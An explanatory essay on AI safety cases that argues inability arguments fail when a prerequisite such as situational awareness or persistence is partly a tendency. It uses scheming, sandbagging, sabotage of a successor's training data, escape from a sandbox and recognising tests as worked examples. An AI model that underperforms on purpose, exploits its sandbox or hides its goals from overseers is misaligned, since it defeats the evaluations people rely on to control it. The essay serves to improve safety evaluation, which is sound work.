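# Why inability arguments in AI safety cases fail when a prerequisite is partly a tendency

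## What is an inability argument, and when does it hold?

An inability argument concludes that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will not cause a certain harm because tests show that it lacks an ability the harm requires. The reasoning is valid when the prerequisite is purely an ability, meaning something the system would succeed at if it tried. It fails when the tests show only that the system did not do something. A model's behavior also depends on its tendencies (what it is inclined to do, and how often), so it can leave a thing undone in every test and still do it later in other circumstances. Some prerequisites for the harms that most worry AI safety researchers combine ability and tendency, notably a model's awareness of its own situation and its pursuit of goals.

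### Safety cases

An inability argument is usually one part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. An independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

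Safety cases were used long before they were applied to AI. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, firms once assured safety by showing that their products followed particular design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave firms little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases developed as an alternative. They are now common in nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that some critics think they create a false sense of assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

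According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, a safety case needs at least a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how these fit together. Claims near the top of a case, such as that the system cannot make cyberattackers more effective, are too broad to prove directly. Claims near the bottom are specific enough to check, such as that the system did not outscore a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tests. Evidence (test results, expert opinion, independent reviews) supports the specific claims, and arguments connect them to the broad ones.

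The arguments in Goemans and colleagues' template are mostly of two kinds. In a decomposition, the author breaks a claim into parts and defends each one, which works only if the parts cover the whole claim. In a substitution, the author replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as replacing "the system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" with "the system fails this set of vulnerability tests". A substitution is only as good as the resemblance between the test and the real task, so the author has to state and defend that resemblance as a separate claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these steps, and a good case lists and answers its defeaters. Many of the errors in inability arguments occur in substitutions.

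### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible reasons for thinking an AI system safe into four types, and illustrates them with reasons to be confident that a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond even if nobody were guarding it, perhaps because the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond if free but is in jail. For an AI system, the jail is measures such as monitoring and isolation. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is able to steal the diamond but has a strong commitment to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. For an AI system, the manager is another AI system whose judgement about safety is at least as credible as a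 human expert's.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these types in roughly that order as systems become more powerful. They rate the evidence from tests of dangerous abilities as potentially strong, meaning that it could show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low without any other argument. But they rate its scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks in a large economy, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as supporting and copying itself profitably on the internet. An inability argument would therefore probably not hold for such a system.

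### The premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The harm requires ability A.
2. A model that has A would pass certain proxy tasks, provided that evaluators elicit its best performance.
3. Evaluators have made a strong attempt at elicitation, and the model still fails the proxy tasks.
4. So the model lacks A, and the harm will not occur, whatever the model is inclined to do.

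A proxy task is a safe test task that stands in for a dangerous real one. Testing whether a model can build a bioweapon by letting it build one would be irresponsible, so evaluators might instead ask it a series of questions related to bioweapon development. Clymer and colleagues give 50% accuracy as an example threshold. In another of their examples, opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, stands in for the much larger task of surviving and replicating online.

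Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard. Evaluators carry out the proxy task themselves, train the model on those demonstrations, and see whether it can now do the task. Failure after this training is much better evidence of inability than failure when the model is only asked to do the task.

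An inability argument applies *modus tollens* (if p then q; not q; therefore not p) twice. First, the model would pass the test if it had capability A, but it does not pass, so it does not have A. Second, the harm would occur only if the model had A, but it does not, so the harm will not occur. Neither step depends on the model's goals, so the conclusion holds for a malicious model as well as a docile one.

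That clause is the argument's main attraction, and writers on safety cases tend to include it in their definitions. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the system cannot cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the inability argument about manipulation as one that holds even for models disposed to manipulate. The alternative is to establish what a model is disposed to do, and the methods for that are immature. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, think that a safety case cannot yet rest primarily on alignment, the agreement between a system's objectives and those its developer intended, because researchers do not agree on how to make a strong argument of that type or on whether one is possible. Anthropic wrote in 2024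 that lack of capability was probably the "cleanest argument" that the models of the day would not cause a catastrophe. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers see the same advantage in an inability claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly.

The clause holds only if every premise is about ability, and authors do not always meet that condition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of arguments from a system's intrinsic limits. In the first, the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. In the second, safety training makes the system refuse forbidden requests across the scenarios that testers tried. A model may be able to do what it refuses to do, so the second example is evidence about a tendency and gives no protection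 if the model or a user finds a way around the training.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a model cannot manipulate people. The model may consistently fail tests of manipulation, or it may lack something that manipulation requires, such as situational awareness, strategic planning or theory of mind (a grasp of what other people believe and want). The second argument is convenient because one missing prerequisite can rule out a whole family of harms. But it depends on the prerequisite being an ability, and it is doubtful that situational awareness is one.

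### A clean case: cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks shows the inability argument in its strongest form. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which introduces the template to a general audience, describes it as spelling out the argument that evaluators already make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

The top-level claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into conventional attacks, which experts understand fairly well from past experience, and novel ones. Inability tests cover only the conventional attacks. For novel attacks, which evaluators may be unable to foresee, the developer has to monitor events after release and be ready to take the model offline.

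The next step is to describe how the harm would come about, using threat models that each consist of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. AISI uses the same label in its own tests and gives the example of a data analyst, who has technical experience but knows little about security. The worry is that the AI model might raise this person's abilities to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. Goemans and colleagues want developers to evaluate at least the easiest threat models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.

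The next step is a set of proxy tasks, in this case "capture the flag" exercises. The examiner hides a string of characters in a target system, and the candidate has to use security skills to retrieve it. Grading is easy because the candidate either retrieves the string or doesn't. One suite tests the ability to discover vulnerabilities, and another tests the ability to exploit them. Each suite has thresholds that correspond to tiers of human attacker. Evaluators would ideally set these thresholds by measuring how non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search to help them.

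Finally, evaluators run the model on the tasks. They can let it work alone, give it hints and oversight, or have human volunteers attempt the tasks with its help. If the scores stay below the apprentice threshold and no defeater succeeds, the results support the claim that the model cannot give a non-expert an apprentice's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That claim in turn supports the conclusion that this threat model poses no unacceptable risk. The same reasoning applies to the other threat models, which together with this one cover conventional attacks.

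This case is straightforward because the motive comes from outside the model. A human attacker wants the vulnerability and will prompt, equip and perhaps retrain the model to get it, so the model only needs to have the ability. The tests are similar, because evaluators also tell the model exactly what to do and push it to do so. Goemans and colleagues remark that sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, matters less in a safety case strictly about misuse. Tendencies can still affect the results, since a model that refuses a hacking exercise scores as badly as one that cannot do it. Anthropic's precautions for elicitation therefore include reading the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model appeared to make a real attempt.

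Even here the argument needs a good deal to be true:

- The threat models must cover the easiest routes to serious harm. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so developers may need help from national cybersecurity authorities.
- Failure on the proxy tasks must imply failure at the real thing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) contains a warning that proxy tasks do not always predict real outcomes reliably, especially where people and AI systems work together. The remedy proposed there is to measure how similar tasks are to one another and to require that a proxy predict performance on similar tasks (with, for example, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25) before anyone extends the finding to dissimilar ones.
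- The thresholds must correspond to real attackers, who may have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment.
- Elicitation must be as thorough as the threat model demands. For sophisticated attackers this means the state of the art: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act over many steps, and fine-tuning, all of which evaluators refine until further effort brings little gain. A hostile state might still hold better training data than the evaluators do.
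- The evaluators must not pick tasks because the model happens to do badly on them, which commercial pressure gives them a reason to do.
- The inability must last as long as the deployment does. Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, a visible gap between the hardest task the model can do and the dangerous one. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training equivalent to a tenth of the original computation; beyond that the developer must write a new safety case.

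AISI accepted from the beginning that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds, and scores have since approached them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models came to complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A later checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated target networks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold of OpenAI's risk framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. Because the company could no longer claim inability, its *Safety overview* (2026) relies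 on stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

None of this shows a problem with the form of the argument. The tests measured an ability, so when models began to pass them, developers could see that they needed a different argument. If elicitation is good, an inability argument about a pure ability tends to fail visibly like this, whereas one that depends on a tendency can still seem sound after it has become false.

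### Scheming and the three factors

The cyber case had a human attacker to supply the motive. In scheming there is none. Balesni and colleagues define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, that is, goals its developer did not intend. The system hides its objectives or its abilities from the people overseeing it, and it follows plans of several steps. It might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities in order to get a lower risk rating, or tamper with the training data of its successor while doing research work for the developer. Balesni and colleagues break the risk down as follows:

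P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

The probabilities can be multiplied because a system cannot cause harm by scheming unless it schemes, and it cannot scheme unless it is able to. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and do not suggest filling in numbers, which would very likely be miscalibrated. Since no probability exceeds 1, the product can never be larger than any one of its factors. Suppose a developer could show that P(can scheme) is at most 0.01. The whole risk would then be at most 1%, even if the middle factor, the probability that a system able to scheme does so, were 1. An inability argument of this kind therefore holds whatever the model is inclined to do.

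A *scheming inability* argument puts a low upper bound on P(can scheme) because the system lacks the situational awareness or reasoning that scheming requires. A *harm inability* argument applies even if the system may scheme. It puts a low upper bound on P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme) because the system could not do enough damage even if nobody tried to stop it. The relevant abilities include cyber offence, sabotage of AI research, and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. A harm inability argument may hold for one use of a model but not another. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a system with superhuman powers of persuasion whose operators use it only for classification, with no room to write out its reasoning, so it has no chance to persuade anybody.

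Harm inability is a lot like the cyber case, since evaluators can instruct a model to try to sabotage a system or exploit a flaw. Scheming inability is more difficult, partly because someone could fine-tune a model to plant vulnerabilities in code even if the model could never have devised such a plan. Balesni and colleagues do not count this as scheming, but they think a full safety case has to address it separately, for instance by showing that nobody has tampered with the training data.

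The larger difficulty is defining the ability to scheme. Balesni and colleagues suppose that the model has a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it. They then test whether the model can realise that a party with opposing goals has some hold over it, realise that it should play along, evade that party or change that party's goals, and then do so. Evaluators who give the model a goal and an incentive have supplied much of what its tendencies would otherwise have to supply, so failure is evidence about ability, much as it is in a capture-the-flag exercise. Situational awareness is harder to supply without spoiling the test, because part of the concern is whether the model works out its situation unprompted. If evaluators record only that a model did not happen to reason about its situation, they have learned something about how it tends to behave in tests, but they have not bounded P(can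 scheme). That tendency bears on the factor that the inability argument was supposed to let them ignore.

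## What makes a prerequisite partly an ability and partly a tendency?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it lacks the inclination. Making the task easier helps in the first case, and giving the model a better reason to do it helps in the second. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) base a definition on this difference in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*.

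They start from the philosophical idea of a disposition, a stable feature defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. Abilities and tendencies have the same structure. A model has a high mathematical ability if it would probably answer hard questions correctly, and a low tendency to explain bomb-making if it would rarely do so even when it had strong incentives. A single observation isn't enough to measure either one, just as we can't tell how fragile a glass is without knowing how much force it takes to break it.

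### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues write both kinds of disposition as the same conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

The letter v stands for the behavior of interest, such as a correct answer or a harmful one. π (pi) stands for properties of the context that might influence the behavior, and θ (theta) for properties of the system itself, which evaluators cannot observe directly. The expression is the probability that the system produces the behavior in that context. To measure a disposition, evaluators hold the system fixed, vary π and record how the probability changes. This produces a curve, whereas an ordinary benchmark gives a single score.

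Abilities and tendencies differ in which properties of the context affect the probability of a behavior. For an ability, the probability varies with demands, which make the behavior harder or easier to carry out. For a tendency, it varies with incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to attempt the behavior.

Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of an ability. The behavior v is a correct final answer, and the relevant parts of π are the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. A useful summary of the curve would be the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds. In their example of a tendency, a user pressures the model, and v is giving out instructions that the developer has disallowed. The relevant parts of π are how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user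 seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is watching, none of which makes the instructions harder to write.

Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which properties matter for AI systems, and that demands and incentives may not be the only way to classify them. They leave open, for example, how to classify time to deliberate. More time makes a hard problem easier, but it may also let a model consider whether to do the task at all.

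The curves can also differ in shape, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show. They begin with item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to measure human abilities. Its usual formula for the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is now a single number for the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty succeeds half the time, and extra ability never hurts.

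Extra tendency can hurt. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, and both get the question wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two S-curves, one rising past a lower limit and the other falling past an upper limit:

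P(success) = A σ(a(θ − b_l)) σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Inability arguments assume that having more of a prerequisite makes a model more likely to succeed. Goemans and colleagues could reason from the easiest cyberattacks to harder ones because a model that fails an easy test of an ability will probably fail a hard one. A failure that comes from a tendency doesn't support the same inference. The evaluator doesn't know whether the model had too little of the tendency or too much, and the amount it has may be right for another situation.

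### Succeeding if it tried

An inability argument has to hold whatever the model is inclined to do, so it needs a notion of ability that doesn't depend on inclination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the best-known candidate, the conditional analysis, under which a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Someone with her arms at her sides is still able to raise them, because she would raise them if she tried. The analysis assumes the motive to act, which is what a safety case needs.

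Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, uses a locked door to distinguish being unable from being unwilling: the lock makes a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. Wang works in coalition logic, a formal theory of what agents and groups of agents can bring about. In this logic, an agent is able to ensure an outcome if at least one of its actions produces that outcome however the other agents respond. It is unable if, for every action open to it, the others have some response that prevents the outcome. Inability is therefore a claim about all the agent's possible actions, whereas a test of a model records only what the model did. As Wang notes, an agent may be able to ensure an outcome and still not choose the action that does so.

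Wang's definition is too weak for a safety case in one respect. An agent whose attack succeeds unless a defender happens to respond correctly counts as unable, because it cannot guarantee success. A developer also has to show that success is improbable.

To infer what a model would do if it tried from what it did, evaluators need to know whether it was trying, which is an awkward question to ask about a language model. Philosophers who have adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning suggest counting a model as trying to do a task when the aim of doing that task best explains its output. Evaluators can check this by altering the question. A model that is multiplying changes its answer when 12 × 7 becomes 12 × 8, but not when 12 × 7 becomes "twelve times seven". Evaluators then discard the outputs that fail the check and judge the model on the rest. If it reliably succeeds on those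 under at least one set of prompts and settings, it has the ability.

If an ability is measured by how often a model succeeds when it tries, a refusal does not count against the ability, because the model made no attempt. Safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. But when evaluators have to discard nearly all the outputs as non-attempts, they have few left to judge.

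The conditional analysis has counterexamples, such as a person who would succeed if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. Perfect safety training would produce a similar case, a model that no prompt could get to attempt the harmful act. Such a model has arguably lost the ability, but a developer who cannot test every prompt is safer assuming it hasn't.

Things that nobody does by trying pose a more serious difficulty. The Encyclopedia uses "ability" for powers that relate agents to actions, so the power to speak French is an ability but the power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Noticing seems to belong with understanding. A model can search a contract for errors when someone asks it to, but it cannot try to notice an error it has no reason to look for, since trying would already mean looking. If a harm requires the model to notice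 something unprompted, then saying what it could do "if it tried" assumes the part of the prerequisite that was in doubt.

### Three kinds of mixture

Ability and tendency can combine in a prerequisite in at least three ways, and each leaves the inability argument in a different condition.

**The harm requires both an ability and a tendency to use it unprompted.** Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with high communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills would suggest. Suppose the feared harm is a model manipulating its own operators. Nobody will ask it to, so it needs both the skill and the inclination to use it. An inability argument can still work here, because lacking the skill is enough to prevent the harm. But the evaluators have to test the skill by telling the model to persuade people as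 well as it can. If they only watch ordinary conversations and see no manipulation, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or just the inclination.

A tendency can build an ability over time. Imagine two AI agents working in a company's computer systems, both able to keep notes, and neither knowing how the company monitors them. One opens only the files its tasks require. The other reads whatever it comes across, including the documentation for the monitoring software. On the first day they would score the same on a test of what they know about the monitoring, but after a month the second would score higher. The Encyclopedia describes a similar theory of human talent, in which a talent is a disposition to maintain and develop a skill. In a safety case, a correct finding that a model lacks an ability can therefore become false because of what the model does during deployment. Buhl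 and colleagues' allowance for better prompting and further training would not cover this, because those are improvements that people make to the model.

Some prerequisites, such as persistence, are mainly tendencies. Many harmful plans require persistence because a first attempt usually fails. A model that gives up after three attempts is normally able to make a fourth. Apart from limits such as the length of text it can process or the budget its operators allow, little prevents it from continuing. In a cyberattack, the model's tendency to give up makes little difference because the human attacker can tell it to continue. When no human is behind the plan, the harm depends on whether the model continues by itself, which an inability argument doesn't address.

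### A practical test

Evaluators can test whether a prerequisite is partly an ability and partly a tendency by keeping the task equally difficult, varying the incentives and cues, and seeing whether success changes.

1. Choose the tasks and fix their difficulty by features that are countable in advance, such as the number of steps. Voudouris and colleagues warn against defining difficulty by what the system fails at. Evaluators who did so would put every failure down to a lack of ability.
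2. Make the tasks easy enough for the model to succeed under at least some conditions. A model that scores zero throughout might lack the ability, or might not have met a strong enough incentive.
3. Change only the incentives and cues, such as whether anyone asks for the behavior, what reason the user gives, and whether anything suggests monitoring.
4. Then hold the incentives fixed and vary the difficulty.

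Evaluators could give a model an eight-step sum on its own, with a note that a patient's dose depends on the answer, or with a note that nobody will check it. If arithmetic is close to a pure ability, the model's score should hardly change across these versions, but it should fall as the evaluators add steps.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested models on a task that requires both an ability and a tendency. They gave models 360 questions, each with a passage of text. The passage contained the answer to half of the questions, and for the other half the correct response was that the question was unanswerable. To succeed, a model must be able to see what the passage supports and must have a moderate level of a tendency they call ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one does not know about. They used system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation)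 to push ten models towards caution, towards boldness, or in neither direction on the same questions. Models pushed towards caution tend to withhold answers they could have given, while models pushed towards boldness give confident answers that are often wrong. An evaluator who ran only the cautious version could easily have mistaken the models' reluctance to answer for an inability to find the answers.

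The same researchers tested whether tendencies help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a classifier on each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability, then added its demands on tendencies. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the neutral prompt, the average score rose from 0.673 to 0.689 with ultracrepidarianism alone, and to 0.693 with all four of the tendencies they studied. On six ordinary benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, and close to zero otherwise. These effects are small, which is unsurprising for exams, where the instructions leave little room for tendencies to affect the answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more when models act over long periods or among other agents.

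One weakness of the test is that a cue can help the model as well as motivate it. For example, "look out for anything odd in the logs" gives the model a reason to look and also tells it where. A model may also fail to respond to a prompt meant to shift its tendency because it follows instructions badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Meta's Llama 3.2 stayed prudent even when they told it to be bold. Their prompts ran in seven steps from −3 to +3, a method that *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends to more traits. The measured tendency closely followed the prompts for most models and tendencies, but only loosely for GPT-4o's introversion, so evaluators cannot assume that a cue has worked. If none of their cues changes the result, a cue they didn't try still might.

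### Does every ability need a motive?

Someone could object that arithmetic is mixed too, because a model has to attempt a sum to get it right, and a model inclined to look weak would get it wrong on purpose. If every performance needs some motive, then every prerequisite is partly a tendency, and calling some of them mixed doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

Evaluators can often supply the motive that every performance needs without changing what they are measuring. For example, asking a model to add two numbers gives it a reason to add them without changing the addition. But if the question is whether a model would notice something unasked, asking it to notice tests a different behavior. Similarly, a model that continues when told to has not shown whether it would persist on its own.

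Sandbagging is a difficult case because the model was asked to do the task and didn't try. This makes the test unreliable, but arithmetic is still an ability. The evaluators still want to know what the model would do if it tried, and they can look for better ways to get it to try.

Whether a prerequisite is partly a tendency also depends on the harm. In Goemans and colleagues' template, finding software flaws is purely an ability, because the hacker will ask the model to find them. If the feared harm is instead that a model searches, unasked, for flaws in its own sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), the model needs both the same skill and an inclination to use it.

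## Why does a failed test not show that the model is unable?

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model would search its sandbox for flaws and use one to get out. They plant a flaw, give the model an ordinary programming task, and run the test 50 times. The model finishes the task every time and never uses the flaw. The developer then writes in the safety case that the model is unable to escape. That may be true, but a model that could easily find the flaw but never looked for it would have produced the same results.

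### The derivation

Call the mixed prerequisite M. In this example, M is finding and using a flaw unprompted. It consists of an ability A (the skill to find and use the flaw) and a tendency T (the inclination to go looking). The ability goes wherever the model goes. The tendency depends on circumstances, so write T(c) for "the tendency is active in context c". The model shows M in a context only if it has the ability and the tendency is active there:

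M(c) = A and T(c)

The argument from failed tests then runs as follows.

1. In the first test, c₁, the model does not show M. So A and T(c₁) are not both true.
2. If two things are not both true, at least one of them is false. So either the model lacks A, or T was not active in c₁.
3. The same holds for every other test. After n failures, either the model lacks A, or T was inactive in all n tests.
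4. The developer wants to know about deployment, a new context d. The model will show M there if it has A and T(d) is true.

The developer can't conclude from step 3 that the model lacks A, because T may have been inactive in every test. The developer also can't conclude that M will be absent in deployment, because T may be active in d. To conclude that the model lacks A, the developer has to add the premise that T was active in at least one test. To conclude that M will be absent without first showing that the model lacks A, the developer has to add the premise that T will stay inactive in every situation the model meets.

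In the cyberattack case, the evaluators ask the model to hack something. This activates the tendency in every test, which supplies the missing premise, so failure does point to a missing ability.

Real models do things some fraction of the time, and the problem carries over to rates. Let a be the chance that the model succeeds when it tries, and t(c) the chance that it tries in context c. The evaluators observe only the product:

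rate of M in c = a × t(c)

A model that shows M in 2% of test runs might succeed whenever it tries but try in only one run out of 50, or it might try every time and succeed in one run out of 50. If both models had a strong reason to try on every run, the first would show M every time and the second would stay at 2%. With dangerous abilities, evaluators may never see this difference. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a system could be able to produce a harmful chemical synthesis route and never reveal it, because no test that evaluators can ethically run brings it out.

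### Evidence in the wrong factor

Balesni and colleagues use a three-factor formula for the risk from scheming. In that formula, a failed test is evidence about "can" if a missing ability caused the failure, and about "will" if an inactive tendency did. The test result alone doesn't identify the cause, but in an inability argument every failure counts as evidence about "can".

Suppose a developer does this, sets "can" to 1% and so reports a total risk of at most 1%. If the model had the ability all along, the true value of "can" is 1, and the risk is low only if "will" is low, which the developer has not argued. Another easy mistake is to count the same failures twice, as evidence that the model can't do the harmful thing and again as evidence that it doesn't want to. If the failures justify dividing the risk by ten, counting them under both factors divides it by a hundred.

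Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini had failed tests of each. The top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the awareness tests measure actions, such as whether the model edits a configuration file, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chose not to act on it.

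If Gemini was the second kind of model, it failed the tests because of its inclinations, and the argument fails at the words "even if it was misaligned". A misaligned model would have different motives, so it might not have produced the same test results. A safety case that uses the results this way assumes that the model will have the same motives in deployment as in testing. Balesni and colleagues give a reason to doubt that, since they define scheming broadly enough to include behavior that first emerges during deployment, from what a model picks up in context.

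*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses DeepMind's inability argument as one branch of a larger safety case and lists the open doubts about it. One is that a situationally aware model could recognise a test and adjust its behavior. The paper rates that doubt as high for the inability branch and "inapplicable" to the branches about control measures, which makes sense because a control argument already assumes that the model is trying to cause harm.

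Evaluators can also make the opposite error and mistake a missing ability for a good tendency. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports tests of AI agents that operate phones, in which an agent could act unsafely, act safely, or fail to do anything relevant at the decisive moment. On a subset of 200 cases, the researchers took away the agents' screenshots. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Someone who saw only the drop in unsafe actions might think the agents had become more careful, when they could no longer see the screen.

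### What are 50 failures worth?

DeepMind's outside reviewers weighed the company's test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the inability claim were true than if it were false. They gave their verdicts in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the behaviors in the awareness tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment.

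Suppose that before testing, the evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the model has ability A. Assume that a model without A never shows M, and that a model with A shows it in a fraction r of test runs. A model with A then gets through 50 runs without showing M with probability (1 − r)^50. Bayes' rule, which turns a prior probability and new evidence into an updated probability, gives

P(A | 0 of 50) = 0.3(1 − r)^50 / [0.3(1 − r)^50 + 0.7]

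| Rate r at which a model with A shows it | Chance that it shows nothing in 50 runs | Probability of A after 0 of 50 | Clean runs needed to bring this below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 10⁻²⁰ | practically zero | 5 |
| 2% | 36% | 13.5% | 186 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 29% | 3,746 |

A model with the ability could plausibly show the behavior 60% of the time when evaluators ask for it and push the model to produce it, and 50 failures would then show that the model lacks the ability. The lower rates are plausible when evaluators only watch to see whether the behavior occurs. At a rate of 0.1%, 50 failures lower the evaluators' probability that the model has the ability only from 30% to 29%, so they learn almost nothing from the test. The result is similar if they start at 5%, since they end at 4.8%.

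In practice nobody knows r, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the evaluators are 90% confident that a model with A would show it in 60% of runs, and allow a 10% chance that the rate is 0.1%. After 50 runs in which the model doesn't show A, the probability that it has A is still 3.9%, and another 50 such runs would lower it only to 3.7%. The first few runs nearly rule out the high rate, but more runs of the same kind do little to rule out the low one. Evaluators in this position would learn far more by testing under conditions that raise r than by repeating the same test.

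### From the test to the deployment

A developer might not care whether the model has A, so long as M rarely happens. The clean record does limit how often M happens under test conditions. The largest rate p that fits the record at 95% confidence is the one at which 50 clean runs would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer. So at that confidence, the evaluators can rule out a model that escapes in more than about 6% of runs.

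Now suppose the true rate is 0.1%. M will probably not occur in the 50 runs, as the table shows. If the developer then uses the model for 100,000 runs, M will occur about 100 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one occurrence over n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behavior. If every query has a 0.1% chance, the total reaches 63% after 1,000 queries and is practically certain after 100,000. Their formula allows the chances to differ between queries, and they found that the total can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behavior.

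These figures rest on two assumptions, one of which is that the runs are independent. If some feature that all 50 tests share, such as a short and easy task, keeps the tendency inactive, the 50 failures have one cause and provide little more evidence than a single failure. Without independence, the expected number of occurrences is still 100, but they may be spread differently. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behavior), so one cue could trigger many occurrences at once.

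The other assumption is that the test and the deployment draw on the same distribution of situations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that the probability of a rare behavior depends on both the model and the prompts. They estimated how often 12 models produce runaway output, such as extremely long answers, on prompts from an artificial distribution built with the help of a second language model. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution, and they warn against reading them as forecasts for deployment.

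OpenAI has tried to make the two distributions match. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies to forecast the rates after release. Their forecasts for three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

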